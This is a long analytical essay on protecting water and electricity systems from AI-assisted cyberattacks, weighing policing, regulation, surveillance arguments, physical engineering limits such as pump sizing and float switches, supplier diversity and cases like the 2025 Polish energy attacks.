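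Other attackers would mind prison but have little reason to expect it. The United States has no extradition treaty with dozens of countries, including Russia and China. In May 2024, US prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev as the alleged administrator of LockBit, a ransomware group that had extracted more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims. He is thought to still be in Russia. Maksim Yakubets of the group Evil Corp has been under indictment since 2019, with a $5 million reward offered, and is thought to be in Moscow. According to TechTarget, every significant cybercrime conviction of recent years involved a defendant in a country that cooperated with the United States. Most of those convicted were affiliates and mid-level operators, while the leaders stayed out of reach.

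Treaties have done little to close these havens. The United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. By mid-2026, 74 states had signed it, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. More than 80 states have joined the older Budapest Convention, but Russia and China have not. A treaty would also do little about a government that sponsors attacks itself, as CSIS suspects Iran did with the American water utilities.

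Hackers pay attention to the risk of punishment. Ken Bagnall, who runs the security company Silent Push, told TechTarget that attackers choose their victims, and the countries where they place their servers, partly by how hard it would be to prosecute them. But this means they can respond to tougher policing by moving, which helps the country they leave more than it helps everyone else.

Timing is a problem even when police can reach the offender. Police in England and Wales take a median of 56 days to bring a charge for a residential burglary, while the strongest AI models can get through a company network in hours. Late action can still undo some of the damage from theft. The FBI froze $679 million in 2025 after victims reported fraud quickly, and its procedure for stopping fraudulent transfers worked 58 per cent of the time. But if an attack cuts off a hospital's electricity, the harm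 to patients cannot be reversed in this way.

An arrest can still prevent the next attack. If each attack has an independent 0.3 per cent chance of leading to an arrest, someone who carries out a hundred of them has about a 26 per cent chance of being caught. Police can therefore catch some habitual criminals over time, but a group that plans a single, very large attack may have no earlier crimes to investigate.

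### What arrests and takedowns have achieved

When police cannot arrest the leaders, they can often seize the servers. In February 2024 agencies dismantled LockBit's network across ten countries, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79 per cent over the following months. Another operation took down 1,025 servers in November 2025, and a third closed two hacking forums with more than 10 million users between them. These operations were successful, but other criminals have partly replaced those they disrupted. TechTarget cites a count of 138 ransomware groups claiming victims in 2025, up from 98 the year before.

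The most careful measurement of the effect of policing concerns a cruder crime, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which the attacker floods a website or network with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell such attacks for a few dollars a month to customers who need no technical skill. In December 2022 the FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized 49 booter domains, about half of those then running, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more.

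*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results of the seizures using millions of attack records and data on traffic to the seized sites. The first wave cut DDoS attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but the second had almost no effect. Over half of the sites from the first wave came back, typically within a day. The returning sites lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, and some operators left the business, yet the volume of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose the targets, so they had little reason to understate the effect.

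A much cheaper measure may have worked better for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was a crime. Vu and colleagues report that the advertisements, which cost a few thousand pounds, kept attacks on British targets flat for six months while attacks on other countries rose. The effect faded soon after the advertisements stopped.

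This is encouraging, because many booter customers resemble the amateurs to whom AI now gives new abilities. Police believe that most are minors, and many wrongly think that what they are doing is legal. The deterrence formula fits a teenager who lives within reach of the police and has a future to lose. Policing may therefore do more about casual AI-enabled actors than one would expect from the 0.3 per cent figure.

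Policing will do less against a committed group than it did against booters, the services that sell DDoS attacks. Police could shut down booters because each one depended on a website that customers could find. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have no public website to seize. Police would also need to stop a larger share of the attackers. A 40 per cent fall in DDoS attacks is a fine result for a few weeks' work, because each attack does limited harm. But if ten groups could each cut off a city's water, stopping four would leave six still able to do it.

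Eoyang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the low arrest rate. They think the United States has put too much effort into defences and too little into finding attackers, since a determined intruder will eventually get through. They want more investigators, more diplomacy and a strategy with measurable goals. This is a reasonable case for spending more on police, particularly against criminals who attack for money. But even if the arrest rate rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per cent, a $1 million crime would still be profitable on average unless the penalty was equivalent to losing more than $33 million.

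### Rules that arrive late or not at all

Regulators can apply the same formula to operators with much better odds, because a power company has a known address, assets and a licence, and can't move abroad to escape a fine. Suppose a company saves $100,000 a year by leaving out a protection, and an inspector checks one company in five each year. Any fine above $500,000 then makes compliance cheaper. This is a strong reason to prefer rules for defenders to threats against attackers, provided the rules exist and require the right things.

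Regulations can take years to come into force. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require covered organisations to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, received many objections about cost, scope and overlap with other duties, and missed its September 2026 target for the final rule. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 11 November. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The attacks on Minnesota's water utilities took place four years after Congress passed the act, but nobody was yet required to report such incidents under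 it.

Part of the delay came from listening to the people who would have to comply, and a hasty rule might have been worse. The EPA, for example, tried to go faster in March 2023, when it required cybersecurity checks at water systems by reinterpreting its old rules instead of going through the long process of writing a new one. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and skipped the required public consultation. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

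Nobody can know whether those inspections would have protected the utilities that attackers hit in 2026. An inspector could have noticed a controller connected directly to the internet, which is easy and inexpensive to find. But many state inspectors were trained to check wells and treatment equipment, and a utility with nobody to fix the problem might still have had the controller exposed a year later. The episode is stronger evidence that a mandate can disappear quickly than that this one would have worked.

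### Compliance that is not security

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is far more ambitious. It applies to almost any product with software in it that a company sells in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. They require manufacturers to assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and handle new flaws and supply updates throughout a stated support period.

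Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents have already undermined this design. The act doesn't demand flawless products, which would be impossible. It asks manufacturers to follow a sound process, and Mayoral-Vilches thinks the process protects buyers only under four assumptions:

- finding flaws takes scarce human skill
- a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale
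- attacks that exploit a flaw are rare enough to stand out
- repairs keep up with discoveries

The act can still work if the first assumption fails, because it lets manufacturers fix the most dangerous flaws first when AI finds more than they can fix. The failure of the other three is more serious. Manufacturers have a product assessed when it goes on sale, and again only after a substantial modification. Suppose a controller passes in January and a new AI model finds a way into it in February. The controller has not changed, so the act requires no new assessment, and buyers still see its conformity mark.

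Defenders also have much less time to patch flaws than they used to. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 flaws for which someone had written a working exploit. The median time from the publication of a flaw to the exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. A water utility that patches during a planned outage every few months cannot keep up. The sample exaggerates the danger of an average flaw because it leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, but a defender seldom knows in advance which ones those will be.

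The paper goes too far when it calls the certificate "false the week after it is signed". Manufacturers must repair flaws throughout the support period, so one that ignores February's discovery breaks the law even though its January assessment stands. A buyer is still better off with a controller whose maker must issue updates. The paper's remedy, continuous testing and defence by AI agents, is also close to what the author's company, Alias Robotics, develops. In the company's own trials, its defensive system cut an AI attacker's success rate from 79 to 14 per cent on a humanoid robot and from 75 to 8 per cent on a robotic lawn mower. These results are promising, but a pump controller has different constraints from a lawn mower.

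The central criticism still holds despite these objections. An assessment measures a product's security against the attackers of the time, and attackers are now improving within months. Essential services have a more basic problem. The act's product requirements generally do not apply to equipment sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it, so a controller installed in 2026 could still be running a pump in 2040 without having had to meet them.

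Rules can also hold back good engineering. Peterson and colleagues expected that after a major breach, companies would put even more effort into familiar techniques that don't work, because everyone recognises them as best practice. Designs that could work would seem experimental and so too risky for an emergency. Writing today's best practice into law could make this worse, because a company that tries something better would also have to prove to an inspector that its design is allowed.

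### Duties without the means to meet them

Small utilities often have nobody to carry out a mandate. After the federal warning about Siemens controllers, John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that another advisory would not fix this. He wanted direct funding, shared tools for detecting attacks and regional coordination. Security companies like his may gain from such spending, but places like Juneau do lack the staff.

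Fines do not help an operator that cannot afford better security. If a town's water utility lacks $200,000 for new controllers, a $200,000 fine leaves it further from buying them, and the town's residents pay. Regulators know this and tend to exempt small organisations. CIRCIA will generally exempt small businesses from its reporting requirement, although National Law Review notes that some will still have to report. Such exemptions are humane and probably unavoidable, but they leave out some of the operators least able to protect themselves.

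National borders limit regulation less than they limit policing. The EU cannot arrest a hacker in Moscow, but it can keep a product off the European market, so a manufacturer in Japan or the United States has to meet its rules to sell there. Products built to those rules may well be sold elsewhere too. This leverage works only on companies that want to sell something, so it does not bind a foreign laboratory that gives away an open-weight model, or the person who downloads it.

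### What mandates do well

Mandates work best when a protection is cheap and well understood but still missing. One example is a ban on factory passwords that are the same on every device. Such a rule doesn't go out of date as AI improves, because it removes a weakness outright rather than relying on attackers being slow. It also covers firms that would otherwise skip the protection and leave others to bear much of the cost of an outage.

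They can also give buyers information that the market does not. A town council comparing two controllers cannot see which one is more secure, so it has little reason to pay extra for the better one, and manufacturers have little reason to make it. Despite his criticism, Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the European conformity mark addresses this problem. Even an imperfect mark helps if products that carry it are safer on average than those without it.

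Reporting duties serve the operators that have not yet been attacked. A utility that finds an intruder has reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits. But its report may allow CISA to connect five apparently separate incidents and warn the sixth target. CISA redesigned its voluntary reporting form in November 2026 to make incidents easier to compare, as MeriTalk describes. The confusion over whether attackers had reached water systems in seven states or twelve shows how much incomplete reports leave out. A report within 72 hours will not help the first victim of a fast attack, but it could protect others if the attacker needs days to reach them.

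The electricity industry offers the best test of mandatory security standards in the United States, but the evidence is suggestive at most. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation enforces standards for the bulk electric system (large power stations and high-voltage lines). In 2019 it fined one company $10 million for 127 violations, so the standards have force, but a large company can still break them repeatedly. The widest known attack on American control equipment in 2026 hit water systems, where no comparable standards apply. That fits the view that mandates help, but large power companies also have more money and specialists than a small town's waterworks. A fairer test would compare bulk power companies with similarly large and wealthy local distributors, which the mandatory standards do not cover.

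On balance, there is a strong case for requiring a short list of basic security measures, especially if small utilities get public money to meet them. The case is much weaker for detailed mandates that try to specify good security in full, because they take years to write and go out of date quickly.

### Watching people or hardening targets

If punishment comes too late, one response is to stop dangerous people before they act. In the best-known argument for this, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban physics research and confiscate glass and batteries, but others would rediscover the secret, some people would hide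 the materials, and sooner or later someone would destroy a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone abhors, and no authority can reliably solve global problems in which states have conflicting vital interests. People's motives also vary so much that a few will want destruction. Since nobody can make everyone's motives safe, Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Against a weapon that anybody could make, the policing would have to include real-time worldwide surveillance.

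Bostrom's argument for surveillance is conditional, which critics often miss. He treats whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true as an open question. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his view that the reason for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Bostrom also sets a high threshold for devastation, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. Losing one city's water would be a disaster far below that threshold, so his argument does not by itself justify watching everyone to prevent it.

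*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the same forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe. This lowers the risk, but less so as more people gain dangerous abilities. If one person in ten million would attack a city's services given the means, a thousand experts will probably include none, while a billion users of capable AI would include about a hundred. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

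The most serious objection to a system able to watch everyone and stop anyone is that it could itself cause a catastrophe. Whoever controlled it would have nearly unlimited power, and no outside force could correct its abuse. The system would also have to be extremely intrusive to work against cyberattacks, because someone preparing an attack with a downloaded model may look like any other person at a computer, while a secret weapons laboratory needs equipment and materials. The monitoring system would also run on computers that an attacker might take over, as Peterson and colleagues argued in 2017.

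Fear of abuse runs through that paper. It distinguishes three kinds of monitoring, which the authors set out for biological weapons and later extend to nanotechnology:

- surveillance from above, in which the state watches everyone, which they think tends to lead to abuse
- mutual surveillance, in which citizens also watch the authorities, which could restrain abuse but would destroy privacy
- automatic monitoring by a decentralised network, which reveals information to people only when someone crosses a limit agreed in advance

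They favour the automatic network but admit it would be difficult to build. An early attempt also shows how easily its safeguards can be dropped. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a system called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked the filtering and encryption. One case proves little about every design, but Bostrom's proposal would have to prevent this kind of failure worldwide.

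Against cyberattacks, Peterson and colleagues have more confidence in hardening the targets. A properly secured system keeps out any intruder, whether a teenager, a foreign intelligence service or an AI, so nobody has to identify the dangerous person in advance. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument that a period of vulnerability ends once it becomes reasonably affordable to stop the technology from causing unacceptable damage. He suspects that no such protection is possible against nuclear weapons. Protection against an attack on a pump is plainly possible, because the engineer who installs the pump can decide what its controller is able to do.

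The difficulty is getting enough operators to harden their systems in time. Peterson and colleagues concede that most of the techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and that an extra cost of just 3 per cent makes wide adoption very unlikely. Attackers need only find the operators who have not adopted them. The paper offers a hopeful comparison with earthquake safety, where cities require owners to strengthen old buildings as they renovate. This is a good model for replacing old controllers gradually, but it depends on building codes, which are a form of regulation.

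## Deciding which failures must be made impossible

A small water utility has more devices than it can protect well, so it has to set priorities. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) recounts how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), part of the US Department of Energy, spent years listing the weaknesses in energy companies' networks and fixing the worst first, and concluded that nobody could patch everything. In 2016 they began work on a method in which the operator decides which physical outcomes it could not bear, then changes the equipment so that no command sent over a network can produce them.

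### From the worst consequence to the engineering change

INL calls the method consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) and divides it into four phases, the first of which ranks the consequences. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) starts from the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and can afford whatever the attack requires. The discussion starts with how much damage the operator could survive, because the operator knows that better than anyone and usually knows little about who might attack or how they would get in.

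The team agrees on a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair. It lists events that would cross the threshold and drops any that nobody could cause through a computer. It then scores each remaining event on six criteria, with 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. In INL's example for an electricity company, the severity of an event as a percentage is

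(3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C) ÷ 70 × 100

where A is the area affected, D the duration, B the number of systems hit, I the owner's loss of confidence in the restored system, S the danger to people and C the cost. The highest possible total is 70.

Freeman and colleagues apply the formula to a power plant accident that involved no attacker. While engineers were commissioning the plant, an electrical interruption knocked out the control system. The steam turbine's lubrication pumps did not start, and the turbine coasted to a stop without oil. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. The event scores 1 for area, because the company could supply its customers from elsewhere, 5 for duration, 3 each for breadth, confidence and cost, and 1 for safety. The formula converts these scores to 38 points out of 70, or 54 per cent.

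In phase 2 the team maps everything that delivers the threatened function, including controllers, data links, maintenance routines and suppliers. The finished map would help an attacker as much as the operator, so INL wants the team to decide who may see it before collecting any information.

In Phase 3, the team takes the attacker's perspective and works out which devices an attacker would have to reach, what they would need to know and where they could learn it. This exposes choke points, the steps at which the operator could stop the attack. Oberhaus describes a natural gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut off fuel to power stations. The team analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

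In phase 4 the team tries to make the harm impossible to cause through a computer. INL calls a change a "protection" only if it achieves this. A change that only helps to detect, slow or recover from an attack is a "mitigation". For example, if a PLC controls the pump that fills a storage tank, a separate float switch can prevent an overflow by cutting the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. This works even if an attacker controls the PLC and orders the pump to run, because the pump has no electricity.

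The industrial security commentator Dale Peterson (2021; not the Peterson of the Foresight Institute paper) likes much of the method but was disappointed that it does not focus mainly on reducing consequences. INL had promoted it on the premise that a skilled attacker will get in whatever the operator does. If so, some of the investigation in phases 2 and 3 seems unnecessary, since an engineer can see that a tank needs a float switch without knowing whose password the attacker would steal. The investigation is easier to justify for a gas network, where nobody knows beforehand which stations to change.

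Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is broader and less prescriptive. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* lists questions for design teams at each stage of a system's life, under 12 principles, and lets the teams choose their own procedure. Wright and Lampe (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook*, give a key question for each principle. One is which features the system could do without, and another is how to turn "what ifs" into "even ifs". The questions are most useful early, when a valve is still only on a drawing and is easy to move.

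Idaho has built CIE into its grants and loans for water projects. Wright (2026) testified to Congress in *Research-Driven Resilience* that 66 per cent of the projects funded for 2026 committed to using it, as did 85 per cent of those funded for 2027. These commitments, made at the planning stage, are good evidence that utilities will accept CIE when it comes with money, but they do not yet show that it has made anyone safer.

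### Leaving the digital contest

AI has strengthened the case for physical limits. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* (2026), Steffenson, who manages sabotage research at INL, observes that defenders have withstood three decades of attacks because they could close each gap before it became a disaster. Steffenson doubts that this will last. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. The most vital functions should therefore not depend entirely on digital defenses keeping up with attackers.

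A defence that stops almost every attack can still be likely to fail over the life of the equipment it protects. Suppose a utility defeats 99 per cent of serious attempts, faces 20 a year and keeps the same controller for 15 years. If the attempts are independent, its chance of defeating all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A float switch avoids this problem because the protection it gives doesn't depend on how many attempts are made.

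Steffenson aims to cap the damage an attack can do, however good the attacker is. Steffenson still wants operators to defend their networks and does not propose disconnecting everything.

The main objection is that redesign is slow and costly. Between 2018 and July 2025, INL's method received more than $40 million in federal funding, and its researchers completed just over 35 training and security engagements with large utilities and defence sites, or about five a year. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony from the same hearing as Wright's, Corman (2026) says 6,000 American towns have hospitals. At five a year, INL would need 1,200 years to visit them all. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) warns that analysing the threats to even a fairly small system often takes enormous expertise and investment.

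Steffenson replies that the price of digital defence keeps rising, which makes a one-time redesign more competitive, but gives no figures. A utility that installs a float switch also still has to protect its billing system, so it can cancel very little of its other security spending. INL has licensed the method to 11 companies and has an interest in its spread.

The objection applies strongly to giving every small town the full four-phase analysis, but much less to the devices such an analysis tends to recommend. Corman runs UnDisruptable27, a project that helps water utilities keep hospitals supplied during a destructive attack. It plans to work with a dozen communities and looks for inexpensive fixes that their own engineers already understand. One community identified five, including one the project's researchers had not thought of. Other towns can copy a valve much more easily than they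 can repeat a consultancy project, although a dozen pilots cannot protect 6,000 towns by themselves.

### A fictional town, before and after

A hypothetical town of 40,000 people has one hospital and one water treatment plant. Its managers begin with what customers can tolerate. Corman reports that most hospitals can operate without water for two to four hours before they must close and evacuate patients. The town therefore decides that the hospital must never lose water for more than two hours. Other customers must never lose it for more than a day, and nobody must ever receive a dangerous dose of a treatment chemical.

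Two events stand out. A sudden change in pressure could burst the main that feeds the hospital, and the plant could overdose the water. An overdose would affect one town for less than a day, so the managers give it 5 for safety and 1 for everything else. Under INL's formula, that comes to 22 points, or 31 per cent, far below the 54 per cent for the ruined turbine, which endangered only people on site. Raising the weight for safety from 2 to 3, the top of INL's usual range, increases the overdose's score to only 36 per cent.

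Adding up weighted scores can hide a threat to life behind low marks for area and duration. INL lets each organisation change the criteria, so the town adds a rule that any event likely to kill customers goes to the top of the list, whatever its total score.

The size of the danger depends on a simple ratio:

dose = chemical added per hour ÷ water treated per hour

Suppose the normal dose is 2 milligrams per litre and anything above 10 is dangerous. The plant treats 600,000 litres an hour at the daytime peak and 200,000 at night, so it never needs to add more than 1.2 kilograms of the chemical an hour. But the utility bought a dosing pump that can add 12 kilograms an hour, to leave room for growth. Software normally holds the pump to the right speed. An attacker who ran the pump at full speed at night could raise the dose to 60 milligrams per litre.

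When the staff map the system, they find that one PLC both sets the pump's speed and reports the dose to the operator. Anyone who controls that PLC could cause an overdose and hide it from the operator. The equipment vendor can reach the PLC remotely. The town should secure that connection, but if it did nothing else, its customers' safety would still depend on a password.

It therefore replaces the pump with one that cannot add more than 1.5 kilograms an hour at any speed, which lowers the highest possible dose at night to 7.5 milligrams per litre. WaterISAC's *’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* suggests sizing pumps this way, and points out that it also helps when a sensor fails by accident.

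The smaller pump could still exceed the limit if an attacker slowed the flow of water below 150,000 litres an hour. The staff add a mechanical switch that cuts the pump's power when the flow drops below 180,000, which caps the dose at 8.3. Running the standby pump at the same time would double the dose, so a hand-operated changeover switch now allows only one pump to have power at a time. A delivery of chemical at twice the expected strength would also double the dose, so workers test each delivery before it goes into the tank. An overdose is impossible only while assumptions like these hold, and the town has to check them again whenever it changes the plant.

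All the new equipment comes close to the ideal Wright and Lampe describe for their own fictional utility: physics governs how it works, it isn't connected to a network, and a worker can check it without a computer.

For the pressure problem, Corman recommends arrestors, devices with no network connection that keep excessive pressure from damaging pipes, much as a circuit breaker protects wiring. Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) suggest a pressure switch downstream of each pump, wired to the pump's controller. If that controller is programmable, an attacker might make it ignore the switch, so the town's electrician wires the switch to cut the motor's power directly.

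| What the attacker attempts | Worst result before | Worst result after |
|---|---|---|
| Overdosing the water | 60 mg per litre, dangerous to 40,000 people | 8.3 mg per litre, below the danger level |
| Bursting the main | Hospital without water for three days | Pumps stop, and staff restart them by hand within 90 minutes |
| Switching off the dosing pump | Untreated water until staff notice | Untreated water until staff notice |

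The last row has not improved, because a device that limits the maximum dose cannot guarantee a minimum. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* makes a similar point about lye, noting that a physical limit can prevent an unsafe level but utilities also want to avoid a poor one. The town still needs secure controls and staff who test the water by hand.

INL's method ignores the likelihood of an attack, but a town council with a budget has to consider it. The council can at least work out how likely an overdose would have to be to justify the dosing changes. Suppose the changes cost $20,000 and last 20 years, or $1,000 a year, and an overdose would do $50 million of harm. The changes are then worth buying if the yearly chance of an overdose without them is above 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but the council only has to judge whether it is higher than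 that.

### One flaw in a hundred places

A town can recover from many failures with its neighbours' help, unless the neighbours have failed too. Suppose a region has 100 utilities, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in one year is about 1 in 13 million. If the utilities all depend on one product and all fail together only when its single flaw is discovered, the chance is 1 per cent, roughly 130,000 times higher. On average, one utility fails per year in both cases, so the average does not distinguish occasional local trouble from a regional disaster.

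The table shows how buying from more suppliers changes the odds. It divides the 100 utilities equally among a number of designs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw that stops every utility using it.

| Number of designs | Chance that 10 or more fail | Chance that 50 or more fail | Average failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 1 |
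| 100 | 1 in 13 million | practically zero | 1 |

With two designs, a large failure becomes twice as likely, but it usually stops only half the region's utilities. With ten, the region should expect to lose ten utilities about once a decade and almost never lose half of them. Whether that is better depends on how many failures the region can handle at once. If its repair crews and water tankers can support ten towns, ten designs are much better than one. If they can support only five, ten designs make it more likely that they will be overwhelmed, though fewer towns will lose water when that happens.

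The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a common-mode failure without an attacker. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, which had little in common except that they used this software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, whereas an attacker who controlled it would have left it in place. Even so, staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some organisations needed days.

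Water utilities also share suppliers. In *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*, Mehta examined 713 CISA advisories, published between 2010 and July 2026, about flaws in industrial equipment that affect the water sector. Four manufacturers, Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and ABB, account for 51.1 per cent of them. Mehta notes that this figure does not measure market share, because a company with many products, or one that researchers study closely, will attract more advisories.

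The attacks themselves are better evidence. In 2023 a group linked to Iran searched the internet for one model of controller and got into some that still had the factory password. The group had at least 11 American targets, including water utilities, a brewery and an aquatics centre. According to an expert in NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran* (2026), the attacks of July 2026 also reached victims outside the water sector because operators in different industries tend to use the same technology.

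Mehta points out that the same controller model may run different software and different pumps at each site. These differences make it harder for an attacker to produce the same physical effect everywhere, but also harder for the manufacturer to repair every site with one update.

Diversity also has drawbacks. Freeman and colleagues explain that an electricity company may choose a single supplier so that its field staff find the same equipment at every site. A second supplier means more training, another stock of spare parts and another stream of updates. For a utility with three employees, the added confusion could easily outweigh the benefit. It makes more sense for neighbouring utilities to choose different suppliers from one another. But there is little reason to expect them to do this on their own, because each utility pays its own costs while the region gains most of the benefit.

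Some diversity is also only apparent, because products from rival manufacturers may contain the same open-source code. Corman warns that these dependencies are poorly understood. If an attacker has an AI model that can find a flaw in each of ten different designs within a week, the ten offer little more protection than one, because the model becomes a common cause of failure. The table's assumption that failures are independent would then no longer hold.

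Mechanical limits avoid much of this difficulty. A batch of float switches may share a manufacturing defect, but an attacker cannot trigger it from another country. Putting one simple physical device beside each digital controller is therefore probably the cheapest form of diversity for a small utility.

### Wide intrusion and limited harm in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, attackers set out to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. The targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams.

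The farms all had the same brand of firewall, which accepted logins from the internet without a second proof of identity, and many devices behind the firewalls still had factory passwords. The attackers disabled the controllers that connected the farms to the local grid companies. The companies could no longer monitor or command the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable because it could absorb the loss of their combined output. The attackers had the reach needed for mass harm, but their targets together did not make up an essential service.

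The heat plants came closer to losing service. At the large one, the attackers had obtained powerful accounts on the internal network and tried to erase the organisation's data, but security software detected and blocked the destructive program. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators reacted quickly and the heating stayed on. The attackers had come in through a private mobile network on which any device could contact any other, a setting CERT Polska found to be common among Polish organisations with similar networks.

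This is good evidence that wide access does not automatically produce wide harm, but it only partly supports Steffenson. Spare capacity limited what the attackers could do to the grid, no matter how skilled their cyberattack was. But at the large heat plant the defenders defeated the cyberattack itself, and at the smaller one the outcome depended on alert staff. A physical limit would have been most valuable at the heat plants, where a longer outage in freezing weather could have endangered lives.

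### How large could a blackout be?

Some published estimates of damage are far larger than anything that happened in Poland. The $1 trillion figure that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann cited in 2017 comes from *Business Blackout*, a scenario Lloyd's published with the University of Cambridge in 2015. In it, malware damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. The cost to the economy ranges from $243 billion to just over $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

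Dividing each figure by the number of people gives a rough check. The lower figure is about $2,600 each, or a little over two weeks of average American output at the time, which is plausible if some areas wait weeks for power. The higher figure is about $11,000 each, or ten weeks of output, which requires severe economic damage to continue long after power returns.

Lloyd's wrote the scenario so that insurers could test whether they would survive such a loss. It assumes that the attack works, so it is only an estimate of how bad a successful attack on the 2015 grid could be. Lloyd's called the event improbable, though technologically possible. Multiplying the estimate by a guessed probability would give a precise-looking number with almost no evidence behind it. No cyberattack since has come close to the scenario. The December 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut off about 225,000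 customers for several hours.

Attackers could also bring down a grid without breaking into an electricity company. Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University argued in *BlackIoT* (2018) that attackers could overload a grid by hijacking air conditioners and water heaters and switching them on together. In their simulation of the Polish grid, a sudden 1 per cent rise in demand set off a chain of failures that cut off 86 per cent of the load.

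Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) by simulating a much larger North American grid and modelling its automatic protections in detail. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Protective relays then disconnect some customers so that the rest of the grid can recover. In the simulations, attacks could split the grid or force these controlled disconnections, but the protections prevented a total blackout in a wide variety of cases.

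The reply is more convincing about an ordinary attack, because a model without realistic protections will exaggerate how far failures spread. But Cardenas later found, with Shekari and Beyah in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could do more damage than one who switched on appliances at random. Controlled disconnection also still leaves the people disconnected without power, and a hospital among them would need its generators.

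The protections must also keep working during the attack. In two of the Polish cases, the attackers deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and could not restart. An electricity company that relies on such relays to contain a sudden surge in demand should put their simultaneous loss near the top of its list of worst events.

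## Disconnecting control systems from outside networks

A utility that cannot yet afford safer pumps can still disconnect its control systems from the networks attackers use to reach them, but this helps only if the service keeps running. In 2021, the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down 8,850 kilometres of fuel pipeline as a precaution after criminals broke into its office computers, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's national cyber agency, cites the case in its 2025 advice, *CI Fortify*. It wants operators to be able to run their vital control systems for three months without any connection to the internet or other networks.

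In July 2026 it followed this with practical instructions, *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*, written with its American, British and Canadian counterparts. The instructions often use "must", but according to a disclaimer this means best practice. Legal duties come from each country's own law, so the guidance is non-regulatory.

### Finding out what has to keep running

The agencies' example is a fictional electricity transmission company. Suppose it delivers 2,000 megawatts through 40 substations. The company first lists its vital systems, the smallest set it needs to deliver electricity. The list includes the control centre's energy management system and the substations' control and safety equipment, but not billing or email.

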